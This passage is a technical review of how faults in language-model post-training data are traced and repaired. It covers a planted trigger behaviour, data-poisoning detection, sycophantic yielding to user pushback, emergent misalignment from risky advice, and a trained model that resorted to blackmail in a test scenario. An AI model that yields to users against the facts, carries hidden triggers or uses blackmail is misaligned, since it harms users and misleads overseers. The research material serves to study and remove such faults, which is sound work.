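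Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested the first step with a tool called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal planted a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples introduced the link, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. In the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The model learned the behavior in all three training runs, each with a different random seed.

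The bonus rollouts were probably a cause of the behavior. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without them weakened the behavior on all three seeds, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts had no effect. An accurate attribution method should therefore have found them.

Nautiyal scored each method by taking as many of its top-ranked rollouts as there were bonus rollouts and counting how many had received the bonus. One method ranked rollouts by gradient size alone, using no information about the behavior.

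| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best method aimed at the behavior | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |

A good score doesn't show that a method has traced the behavior. The methods aimed at the behavior did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone (the last row) reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best of those methods on two of the three seeds.

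This happens because of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of four answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four rewards are equal, the results are all zero and the group has no effect on the model. If the rewards are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the results are about 1.7 for the first answer and −0.6 for each of the others, so the update can be large. The bonus created differences within groups, which led to large gradients. Ranking by gradient size therefore picked out the steps in which the model was learning something, which were largely the steps with the bonus.

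These methods also could not distinguish between rollouts within a step, because they used one gradient for the whole step. Within the early steps that changed the model, every method, including random ranking, scored within about 3 percentage points of chance. A developer who relied on such a ranking would delete good and bad rollouts together.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The logs did not include the original text, so the model generated new answers from a checkpoint saved at step 100. Here the confounding factor was fluency, the probability the model assigns to an answer. By step 100 most answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. On all three seeds, fluency predicted which answers contained the word at least as well as any gradient method did on the same answers.

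After a correction for fluency, the results varied across the three seeds. The AUC was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 for the direction of the gradient, and 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737 for its size. When the second model wrote a fresh set of answers, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hardly better than guessing.

Nautiyal found a signal on all three seeds by comparing the gradient of only the trigger tokens, those that spell QZXBT, with a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. The cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With an artificial target, in which QZXBT was placed at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. In the gradient of a whole answer, the other tokens probably obscure the few that matter. This suggests scoring short passages instead of whole answers.

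These results come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model with one planted behavior. The effect of gradient size depends on how GRPO scales rewards and may differ under PPO or DPO. A text search for QZXBT would also have found nearly all the bonus rollouts. It is not known whether the token-level signal would appear for a trait such as flattery, which is spread across a whole answer.

Attribution can also run during training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses an approximate form to filter PPO rollouts before the policy learns from them. A developer who discovers a fault after release can examine the original rollouts only if someone saved them, along with their rewards and some checkpoints. The records also need to go back far enough. In Nautiyal's test, a method that selected only late rollouts found none of those that had received the bonus, because the bonus had ended hundreds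 of steps earlier.

### Controls to run before trusting a ranking

Every attribution method puts something at the top of its ranking, even if the fault has a diffuse cause and no small set of examples is responsible. Nautiyal proposes a checklist for reinforcement learning, and most of it applies to preference pairs as well. Together with checks from the other studies, it suggests the following:

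- Rank the same data at random, by gradient size and by answer length. A method that can't beat these rankings has not traced the fault.
- Work out the best score that the method could possibly achieve. If many examples share one gradient, no ranking can separate them.
- Build the target from faulty answers that the model really gave, and take any trusted pairs from the same source as the training data.
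- Check whether fluency alone predicts the fault equally well.
- Repeat the ranking with new samples of answers and, if possible, with models trained from different random seeds. Examples that rank highly every time are better suspects.
- For activation methods, add the direction to an earlier checkpoint and see whether the fault appears.

It also helps to change the faulty example and see which influence scores fall. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, did this with image classifiers. They gave a misclassified image a random label, blurred or rotated it, and recomputed the influence of every training image. The scores of poisoned images fell consistently, while those of clean images showed no clear trend. These changes identified the poisoned images more reliably than the original scores did. For a language model, the equivalent might be to remove the suspected trigger from the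 prompt, or to replace the flattering answer with an honest one. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference data.

Reviewers should then read some of the top-ranked pairs mixed with random ones, without knowing which are which. Min and colleagues found 47 mislabeled pairs among the top-ranked ones and 13 among the random ones, so their ranking helped reviewers find about 3.6 times as many per hour of reading. If the two counts had been close, the ranking would have been of little use.

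Reading the top-ranked pairs shows how many of them are bad, but not how many bad pairs rank lower. To estimate that, a developer can plant some errors in the data, train a test model on it and see where the planted pairs rank. If 150 of 200 planted pairs appear among the top 10,000, the method finds about 75% of such errors there, give or take 6 percentage points. The real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones, so it is safer to treat this figure as an upper limit on the share of real errors found.

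## Does removing the flagged feedback cure the fault?

A developer can use a ranking to choose which examples to delete, but has to retrain the model to see whether the fault goes away. Researchers have tried this on several OLMo models, whose training data are public. Deleting the flagged examples removed most of the tendency to comply with harmful requests but had no effect on the tendency to give in when users push back. For most broad chatbot habits, it worked no better than deleting examples at random.

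### Harmful requests with a word limit

The clearest success is Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 7B. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, and the SFT model refused every time. After DPO, the model still refused the plain request, but when the prompt added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time. Nobody had planted this fault, and it was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

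Goodfire compared the repairs on 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. These prompts were separate from the 150 artificial ones used to build the ranking. For each repair, Goodfire edited the 378,000 preference pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and compared the new model with one retrained on the unedited pairs. As a control, it also deleted equal numbers of pairs at random. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for harm.

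| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals, and a small loss in math |
| Drop every pair with an answer from four source models | 84% | No significant change in math |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, left more than a third of the fault in place. Ranking by activation differences worked best for deleting this many pairs, but the language-model judge and gradient similarity did better when Goodfire deleted the fewest.

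Swapping labels worked better than deleting pairs because it turned pairs that trained the model to comply into pairs that trained it to refuse. Math performance fell further as more labels were swapped, perhaps because some of those labels had been correct.

The largest improvement came from deleting by source. A pool of 20 models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. For each model, Goodfire calculated what share of its chosen answers appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair that included an answer from the four worst models. This probably removed far more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, the chance that a pair avoids all four would be

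16/20 × 15/19 ≈ 63%

so Goodfire would have dropped about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000. Four ranking methods also picked four different sets of models, and the 84% is probably the result for the best set. That makes it weaker evidence against those particular models than it first appears.

The search costs given earlier ($30 for activation differences, $320 for gradient similarity and $500 for the judge) do not include retraining. A developer who doesn't know how many pairs to delete has to retrain for each number they try, and Goodfire tried 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000. One DPO run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct cost about $1,550. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model should cost much less, but retraining a large model can cost more than the search.

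### Giving in to the user

Goodfire's method failed on a different fault, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook said otherwise. The share of objections that made the model switch to a wrong answer, called the sycophantic agreement rate, rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed at about that level through the final reinforcement learning.

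The DPO data had about 260,000 pairs in three parts. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Another 10,000 were longer conversations. The remaining 125,000 came from delta learning, which needs no judge because a stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker one writes every rejected answer. Here the stronger model was Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and the weaker one was Qwen3-0.6B (600 million).

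Blank and colleagues found no pair that openly showed the fault. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers made the requested correction. A language-model judge checked every pair for agreement with the user's opinions or beliefs and found it in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore favored correcting the user, the opposite of the rater bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

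Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by activation differences, as Goodfire had done, and deleted up to 60,000 of them, or 23% of the data. The retrained models were no less sycophantic. A poor ranking could explain this, so they also tried logit-linear selection, which scores each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Deleting the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy either. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, a model trained on only those 25,000 pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

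The strongest evidence for a diffuse cause does not depend on any ranking. Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples of the delta-learning pairs:

| Delta-learning pairs used in DPO | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A random 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the level of the released DPO model. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had come from the delta-learning part, 65,000 pairs would have remained in that part, which corresponds to a rate of about 30% on this curve. These figures suggest that deleting 60,000 pairs could hardly have worked.

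### How the gap between two teachers carries the signal

The fault can spread through harmless-looking pairs because DPO learns whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In delta learning, the teacher that wrote an answer determines its label. Let C be the teacher that writes the chosen answers and R the one that writes the rejected answers. If someone shuffles a pair, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂:

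log[ p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁) ] − log[ p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂) ]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each teacher writes answer y to that prompt. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore

r(y) = log[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]

An answer gets a high reward if C is much more likely than R to write it. Being correct raises an answer's reward if C is correct more often than R, but so does showing any other habit that C has and R lacks.

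Giving in to the user is one such habit. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, a ratio of about 22.5. If the policy learned the difference between the teachers perfectly and applied it to conversations where the user objects, an answer that gives in would get a reward of roughly ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1. The data contain almost no such conversations, so the policy must be extending what it learned from other prompts, which the formula does not explain.

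Blank and colleagues could still test the prediction by changing the teachers. They had nine models write new answers to the delta-learning prompts and trained OLMo 3 on 15 combinations. The log of the ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The next table shows seven of the combinations.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Ratio | Trained model |
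|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 2.6 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 2.0 | 29.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 1.7 | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

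The gap between the teachers matters more than how sycophantic they are. OLMo 2 7B gave in more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but it produced a much less sycophantic model when used as the chosen teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the chosen teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the trained model gave in far more often than either teacher. SFT on the chosen answers alone, without rejected answers to contrast them with, raised the rate only to 21%. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

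The first and last rows show the effect of swapping every label in the delta-learning data. The rate was 38.1% with the original labels (35% in the study's text) and 0.6% with reversed labels. Those rates come from 11 objections that never suggested another answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model with reversed labels still gave in 81.7% of the time, so the cure was incomplete. Reversing the labels had also trained the model to write like one with 600 million parameters. Its accuracy on the full set of test questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original labels, partly because it often ran out of space before stating an answer.

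Much of the problem came before DPO. The SFT model already gave in to 97.5% of objections that named a wrong answer, and the DPO model gave in to 96.7%. Undoing DPO perfectly would bring the headline rate back to 12%, but the model would still give in to nearly all objections of this kind.

### Why more data from the same teachers doesn't help

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly a fixed pair of teachers ties the label to an irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points. Let p_C and p_R be the shares of each teacher's answers that have the feature. Someone who sees only whether each answer has it, and guesses when there is no difference, can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

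½ + ½ |p_C − p_R|

If the stronger teacher uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the weaker one in 40%, the accuracy is 65%. Adding pairs from the same two teachers leaves it at 65%, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The overall figure can also hide larger gaps within subjects. One teacher may use a feature more often than the other in math and less often in coding. These gaps can cancel on average, but a model can still learn each one separately.

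With the same numbers, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 42% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.6), and only the rejected one does in 12% (0.3 × 0.4). To make bullet points uninformative, a developer would have to delete enough of the first group to match the second, which is 30% of all pairs. In general this share equals p_C − p_R, the gap between the teachers' rates. The developer also has to know which feature to look for, and might have to correct for many features at once.

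Drawing answers from many models is more practical, because the gap then varies from pair to pair and partly cancels out. Curci and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B's original multi-model data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 percentage points, while data from single pairs of teachers lowered it slightly. Using more teachers recovered some of the benefit for most models, even without a judge, but it doesn't remove every bias, because a feature can be more common in stronger models as a group.

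Blank and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, the rate was 21.1%, so leaving out the delta-learning pairs removed about 55% of the increase caused by DPO. Deleting 60,000 individually ranked pairs had removed none of it. The original preference data for another model, Tülu 3 8B, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept those prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the answers, the rate rose to 27.0%.

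In both the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 studies, knowing which model wrote an answer was thus more useful than knowing the pair's individual rank. Recording this takes almost no effort, but a repair can use it only if the developer has kept the record.

### Habits that survive deletion

Rosser and Lee tried deleting SFT examples instead of preference pairs. They started from the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B and selected seven behaviors that were more common after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, leaning liberal on political questions, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked about 25,000 training examples by several attribution methods, deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and scored the model's answers to 100 test questions.

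For most behaviors, deleting the top-ranked examples did no better than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less often. The model's habit of presenting both sides weakened as Rosser and Lee deleted more examples, but it weakened just as much when they chose the examples at random.

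They also edited the examples to remove every bold marker, but this did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. This result particularly needs replication, because the amount of bold text can depend on the test questions and the prompt format.

Refusal was the exception, because deleting the examples that a judge or a probe ranked highest did make the model refuse less. When Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding problems, it did not learn to refuse, but it did once they added back the top-ranked 25% of examples. Those examples were therefore a cause of refusal, and coding problems could not substitute for them.

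The same methods worked when the cause was known. As a positive control, Rosser and Lee used the mix described earlier, in which half of the 12,000 training examples gave risky financial advice. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they retrained the model without the 6,000 examples that method selected.

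| Examples deleted | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random 6,000 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Top 6,000 by influence function (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Top 6,000 by activation differences | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Top 6,000 by probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Top 6,000 by judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| All 6,000 risky examples | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge's deletions completely removed the planted fault, so broken tools alone don't explain the failures on ordinary habits. But the planted fault, which served as the control, was much easier to remove because the bad examples were numerous and easy to recognize.

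The main experiment was also limited because Rosser and Lee trained only small LoRA adapters on 1% of the SFT data to save computing time. The resulting model gave a usable, in-role answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model. In one case deletion seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every other behavior too. Deletion might have a different effect in a full training run or in one on preference pairs.

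### Taught by everything, or there already?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Thousands of examples may each teach a little of the habit. Or the model may have learned before SFT that chatbots behave this way, and SFT only brings the habit out by teaching the model to act like one. Deleting the flagged examples would fail in both cases, but the remedies differ.

Several of their results favor the second explanation for most of the habits. Training only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems, brought out political leanings and both-sides answers. The mid-trained model also showed many of the habits when the researchers began its reasoning with "Okay," to nudge it into the role of an assistant. Mid-training had included chat data similar to the SFT examples. When Rosser and Lee started from a model without mid-training, deletion worked somewhat better, especially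 for the habit of validating feelings.

This evidence is not conclusive, because coding answers could also contain faint traces of every habit. The habit of validating feelings doesn't fit either explanation well. SFT seemed to have actually taught it, but deleting the most relevant examples from the mid-trained model's SFT data did not remove it.

A better way to tell the explanations apart is to keep the prompts and change who wrote the answers. If the fault depends on the writer, it comes from the answers. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports such a test. Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared with the original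 OLMo answers, which other companies' models had written. The traits therefore came from the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers, and pretraining alone did not produce them.

The researchers then looked for small sets of prompts that mattered most. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about the year, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's removed the confusion. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. A replacement answer gives the model an example of different behavior. After a deletion, the model learns how to behave from the remaining Gemini answers, which seem to produce the same trait.

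Gemini also expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. Unlike the first two traits, this varied with the set of prompts but hardly at all with which model wrote the answers, so replacing one model's answers with another's would not have fixed it.

Deleting preference pairs can also fail to cure a fault because the fault came from an earlier stage of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, with later stages such as reinforcement learning adding little. The researchers caution that other model families may differ.

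### When deletion should work

Even a fault that comes entirely from bad examples can survive the deletion of the worst ones, if the remaining examples are enough to cause it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then deleted 20% of the examples and retrained 12 times for each test:

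- Deleting a random 20% made almost no difference.
- Deleting the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

The ranking was therefore informative, but the repair was still weak because a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to produce the full effect. Deleting 20% left 4,720 examples, 16 times that many.

The rule for planted backdoors applies here too: retraining can remove the fault only if the identified fraction α exceeds 1 − n/N, where N examples cause the fault and n are enough to sustain it. A developer who knows neither number can still estimate their ratio. If the fault appears in full after training on a random share f of the data, that sample contains about fN of the responsible examples, so n/N is at most about f. The fault can therefore weaken only if

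α > 1 − f

For the career advice, f is 0.05, so developers would have to find and delete more than 95% of the responsible examples. The rule assumes that all examples are equally influential. Paulo and colleagues' results show that they are not, so a good ranking can do slightly better than the rule predicts, as theirs did.

If a fault grows gradually, the developer can use a curve like Blank and colleagues' to find how much data to delete. To bring sycophantic agreement down to about 14%, close to the SFT level, the developer would have to delete at least 92% of the 125,000 delta-learning pairs, leaving no more than 10,000.

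Whether it is practical to delete 95% of the responsible examples depends on how many there are. If 500 pairs were planted, the developer deletes 475 of them and perhaps some innocent ones. If the cause is diffuse and every example contributes, the developer has to delete 95% of the data. The same is true if the habit was already present and any chat data can bring it out, so the developer could remove the habit only by giving up most of the training.

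Preference data can be an exception to the rule because some pairs train the model against the fault, as Goodfire's lowest-ranked pairs did. When the pairs for and against a fault nearly cancel out, deleting some of those that reinforce it can let the opposing pairs outweigh the rest, so the repair doesn't require finding almost all of them. This may be why deleting 8% of the pairs removed 63% of the harmful behavior.

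Deletion is best suited to narrow faults. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) describes faults that arise because developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each with its own accidental patterns. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Haiku's training data are not public, but Tülu 3's are, and the paper traces many such faults in Tülu 3 to identifiable patterns in its SFT examples. If one chunk is responsible, the developer can delete or rewrite it. But some of these faults come from an imbalance between chunks, in which case adding examples of the missing kind may work better than deleting any.

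Useful skills can survive very large deletions, because many examples can teach the same skill too. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on Open Assistant, a public set of example conversations, which made it better at following instructions but raised harmful outputs by about 2%. Training on only the 5% of examples that an activation-based filter ranked safest improved instruction following just as much, with substantially fewer harmful outputs. But the fault was small to begin with, and general chat examples may tolerate large deletions better than specialized data would.

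A developer can estimate f before paying for a search by repeating training on random samples of, say, 10%, 25% and 50% of the pairs. At the rate for Olmo 3 Instruct, a DPO run on 10% of the pairs would cost about $155. Smaller samples mean fewer training steps, so the developer should repeat the examples to keep the number of steps the same. If 10% of the data produces the whole fault, a ranking has to find more than 90% of the responsible examples to reduce the fault, and most of the methods in the previous section did not achieve this in realistic tests. The developer can then train on answers from another model family to learn whether to replace the answers or look for the cause in an earlier stage of training.

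## When is it better to correct labels than to delete them?

Relabeling keeps pairs that deletion would discard, but the developer needs a reliable source for the new labels. The best-known error in public preference data, which came to light in 2023, shows that this source can be hard to choose.

### The answers that scored 10

The error was in UltraFeedback, the public data set mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt. GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score, separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a written critique. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes the data set as the only one of its time with both scores and written feedback. Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the pairs by score and discovered the error because some useless answers had harsh critiques but the top score of 10.

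Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) explained in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. As a result, some of the worst answers in the data set had become the chosen ones.

To find them, Argilla ran the critiques through a small classifier that labels text as positive or negative. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. But the classifier made mistakes, rating one critique 99% positive even though GPT-4 had written that the model "provided no output". Argilla later put the number of problem cases at about 2,000. That is roughly 3% of the 61,100 training pairs that *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) lists for the version used to train Zephyr 7B, a chat model from Hugging Face.

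The developer suggested dividing the faulty scores by 10, which turns a 10 back into a 1, and then rebuilding the pairs. This is better than swapping the labels in the existing pairs, because the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. After a swap, the new chosen answer would be the best of those three only about a third of the time.

### Notus and Zephyr

While working on that fix, Argilla tried a much broader one. It ignored the overall scores and ranked the answers by the average of the four ratings. This changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs (some 30,000), 15 times as many as the error had affected. Argilla then trained a new model, Notus 7B, with Zephyr's DPO recipe, so that Notus and Zephyr differed only in their preference data.

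| Test | Zephyr 7B | Notus 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate against a reference model) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Average of six other academic tests | 51.27 | 52.65 |

The chat results are practically tied. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so Notus's lead is about seven answers, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point from chance alone.

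Even a large difference would not have shown the error's effect, because about 28,000 of the changed pairs were unrelated to it. Correcting the 2,000 bad pairs may have helped while the other changes did harm, or the reverse. Isolating the effect would require training a third model on the original pairs with only the faulty scores corrected. According to dvilasuero's edit to the Notus model card, Zephyr's developers ran an extra experiment to check the new labels. But Argilla left open whether corrected scores would work better than averaged ratings.

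The TruthfulQA result is unreliable for another reason. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and UltraFeedback contains some of its questions. Both models therefore trained on some test questions, but with different labels, and Notus's lower score may only reflect those labels.

### Ten reward models as a panel

Most preference data come without critiques, so a developer needs another way to find suspicious labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each time with the pairs in a different order. They then calculated the strength of each preference:

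strength = average over the ten models of [ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ]

About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the label. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

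Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models for the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation pairs. When the researchers swapped the labels in those groups and trained again, accuracy improved considerably. The weakest pairs therefore contained useful information that deletion would have discarded.

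It is less clear whether swapping labels also beats deleting them in the full data set, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the two directly. Deletion should help too, because the models they trained on only the strongest pairs did not lose accuracy as training went on. Soft labels, which treat a label as possibly wrong, worked about as well as swapping on the weakest 10% of pairs.

In full training runs, the reward models with swapped or soft labels were more stable than the ordinary reward model on validation pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled. The ordinary model did better on the original validation labels, but those labels contain the same kinds of error as the training data. The policies trained with the corrected reward models gave clearly better answers to harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and slightly better answers to ordinary requests.

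This method can only find labels that go against the general pattern, because the panel learns from the same data it is checking. If most raters favored flattery, the honest votes would look like errors, and swapping them would make the bias worse.

A panel that learns from trusted labels avoids this problem. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million public preference pairs. They trained one reward model only on pairs that people had carefully checked. They then used it with language-model judges and their best reward model so far to decide which other pairs to keep. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million accepted pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels swapped, raised the average to 88.6.

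This comparison is the strongest evidence for relabeling over deletion, because the first model was in effect trained without the pairs that the second model used with corrected labels. The evidence applies to reward models, and the corrections relied on a large collection of human-checked labels.

### How accurate do the flags have to be?

Suppose a developer flags F labels and a share q of them are really wrong. Swapping all of them corrects qF labels and breaks (1 − q)F, so the number of errors changes by

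(1 − 2q) · F

Swapping flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are right. Deleting them can help even when the flags are much less accurate, because it lowers the share of wrong labels whenever the fraction of flags that are right is higher than the error rate in the data as a whole.

A language model's flags may be right less than half the time. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly swapped some of the labels in a set of 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RW-DPO, their modified form of DPO. RW-DPO flags a pair when the model clearly contradicts the pair's label. It flagged 30–31% of the swapped labels but also 11–13% of the unswapped ones. About 24% of the flags were right when 10% of the labels had been swapped, and 50% were right when 30% had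 been. The next table estimates what would happen if a developer acted on those flags.

| Wrong labels at the start | After deleting the flagged pairs | After swapping the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 25.6% | 30.1% |

With 10% errors, swapping would correct about 600 labels and wrongly reverse almost 2,000 correct ones. Deletion would lose those good pairs instead of reversing them, which fits Yeh and Li's result with automatic flags. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, since UltraFeedback has errors of its own and some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

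Flags are far more accurate when the errors are obvious. In a simulation where labels were wrong only on clear-cut comparisons, RW-DPO found 95% of the errors, and 91% of its flags were right, so swapping the flagged labels would have worked well.

No method can reliably judge a close comparison from one label. Luo and colleagues considered an ideal case in which the developer knows the true reward gap d between the two answers and only has to decide whether someone reversed the label. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the chance of deciding wrongly is at least

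1 / (1 + e^|d|)

If 80% of raters prefer the better answer, the gap d is 1.39 and the chance of error is 20%, because an honest rater picks the other answer one time in five. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps of around ln n. For UltraFeedback's 61,100 training pairs, that is about 11, so raters would have to agree more than 99.99% of the time. A developer who wants to be sure about a close pair has to collect more labels for it.

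A flagged pair may also be too difficult for the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by their loss under models not trained on them. Swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of a small, high-quality data set did not help, which suggests that most of those labels were right. They then compared several treatments of UltraFeedback by win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

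| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original labels | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspicious labels swapped | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO with soft labels on every pair | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| DPO without the hardest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Deletion looks much better here, but the comparison is uneven because the two repairs dealt with different pairs. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, chose which labels to swap. The result also doesn't mean that hard pairs are bad data, since larger models could use more of them. In a test on the smaller data set, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

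### Soft labels

A soft label avoids the choice between trusting a label and reversing it. Let P be the model's probability for the recorded choice and α the estimated chance that the label is wrong. The loss becomes

L = −(1 − α) · log P − α · log(1 − P)

which is lowest when P equals 1 − α. With α at 0.3, training aims for a 70% preference. With α at 0.5 it aims for a tie, and with α at 1 it reverses the label. If the model starts out undecided, the push on the reward gap is proportional to 0.5 − α, so an α of 0.4 leaves a fifth of the usual push.

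Soft labels need to target the doubtful pairs. Wang and colleagues applied them only to pairs with negative strength, and the reward model improved. Luo and colleagues applied one soft label to all pairs, with α set to the true error rate, and the policy did worse than with ordinary DPO. In the next table, 50% means a model's answers were as good as those of a model trained with DPO on the original, unswapped labels.

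| Method | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
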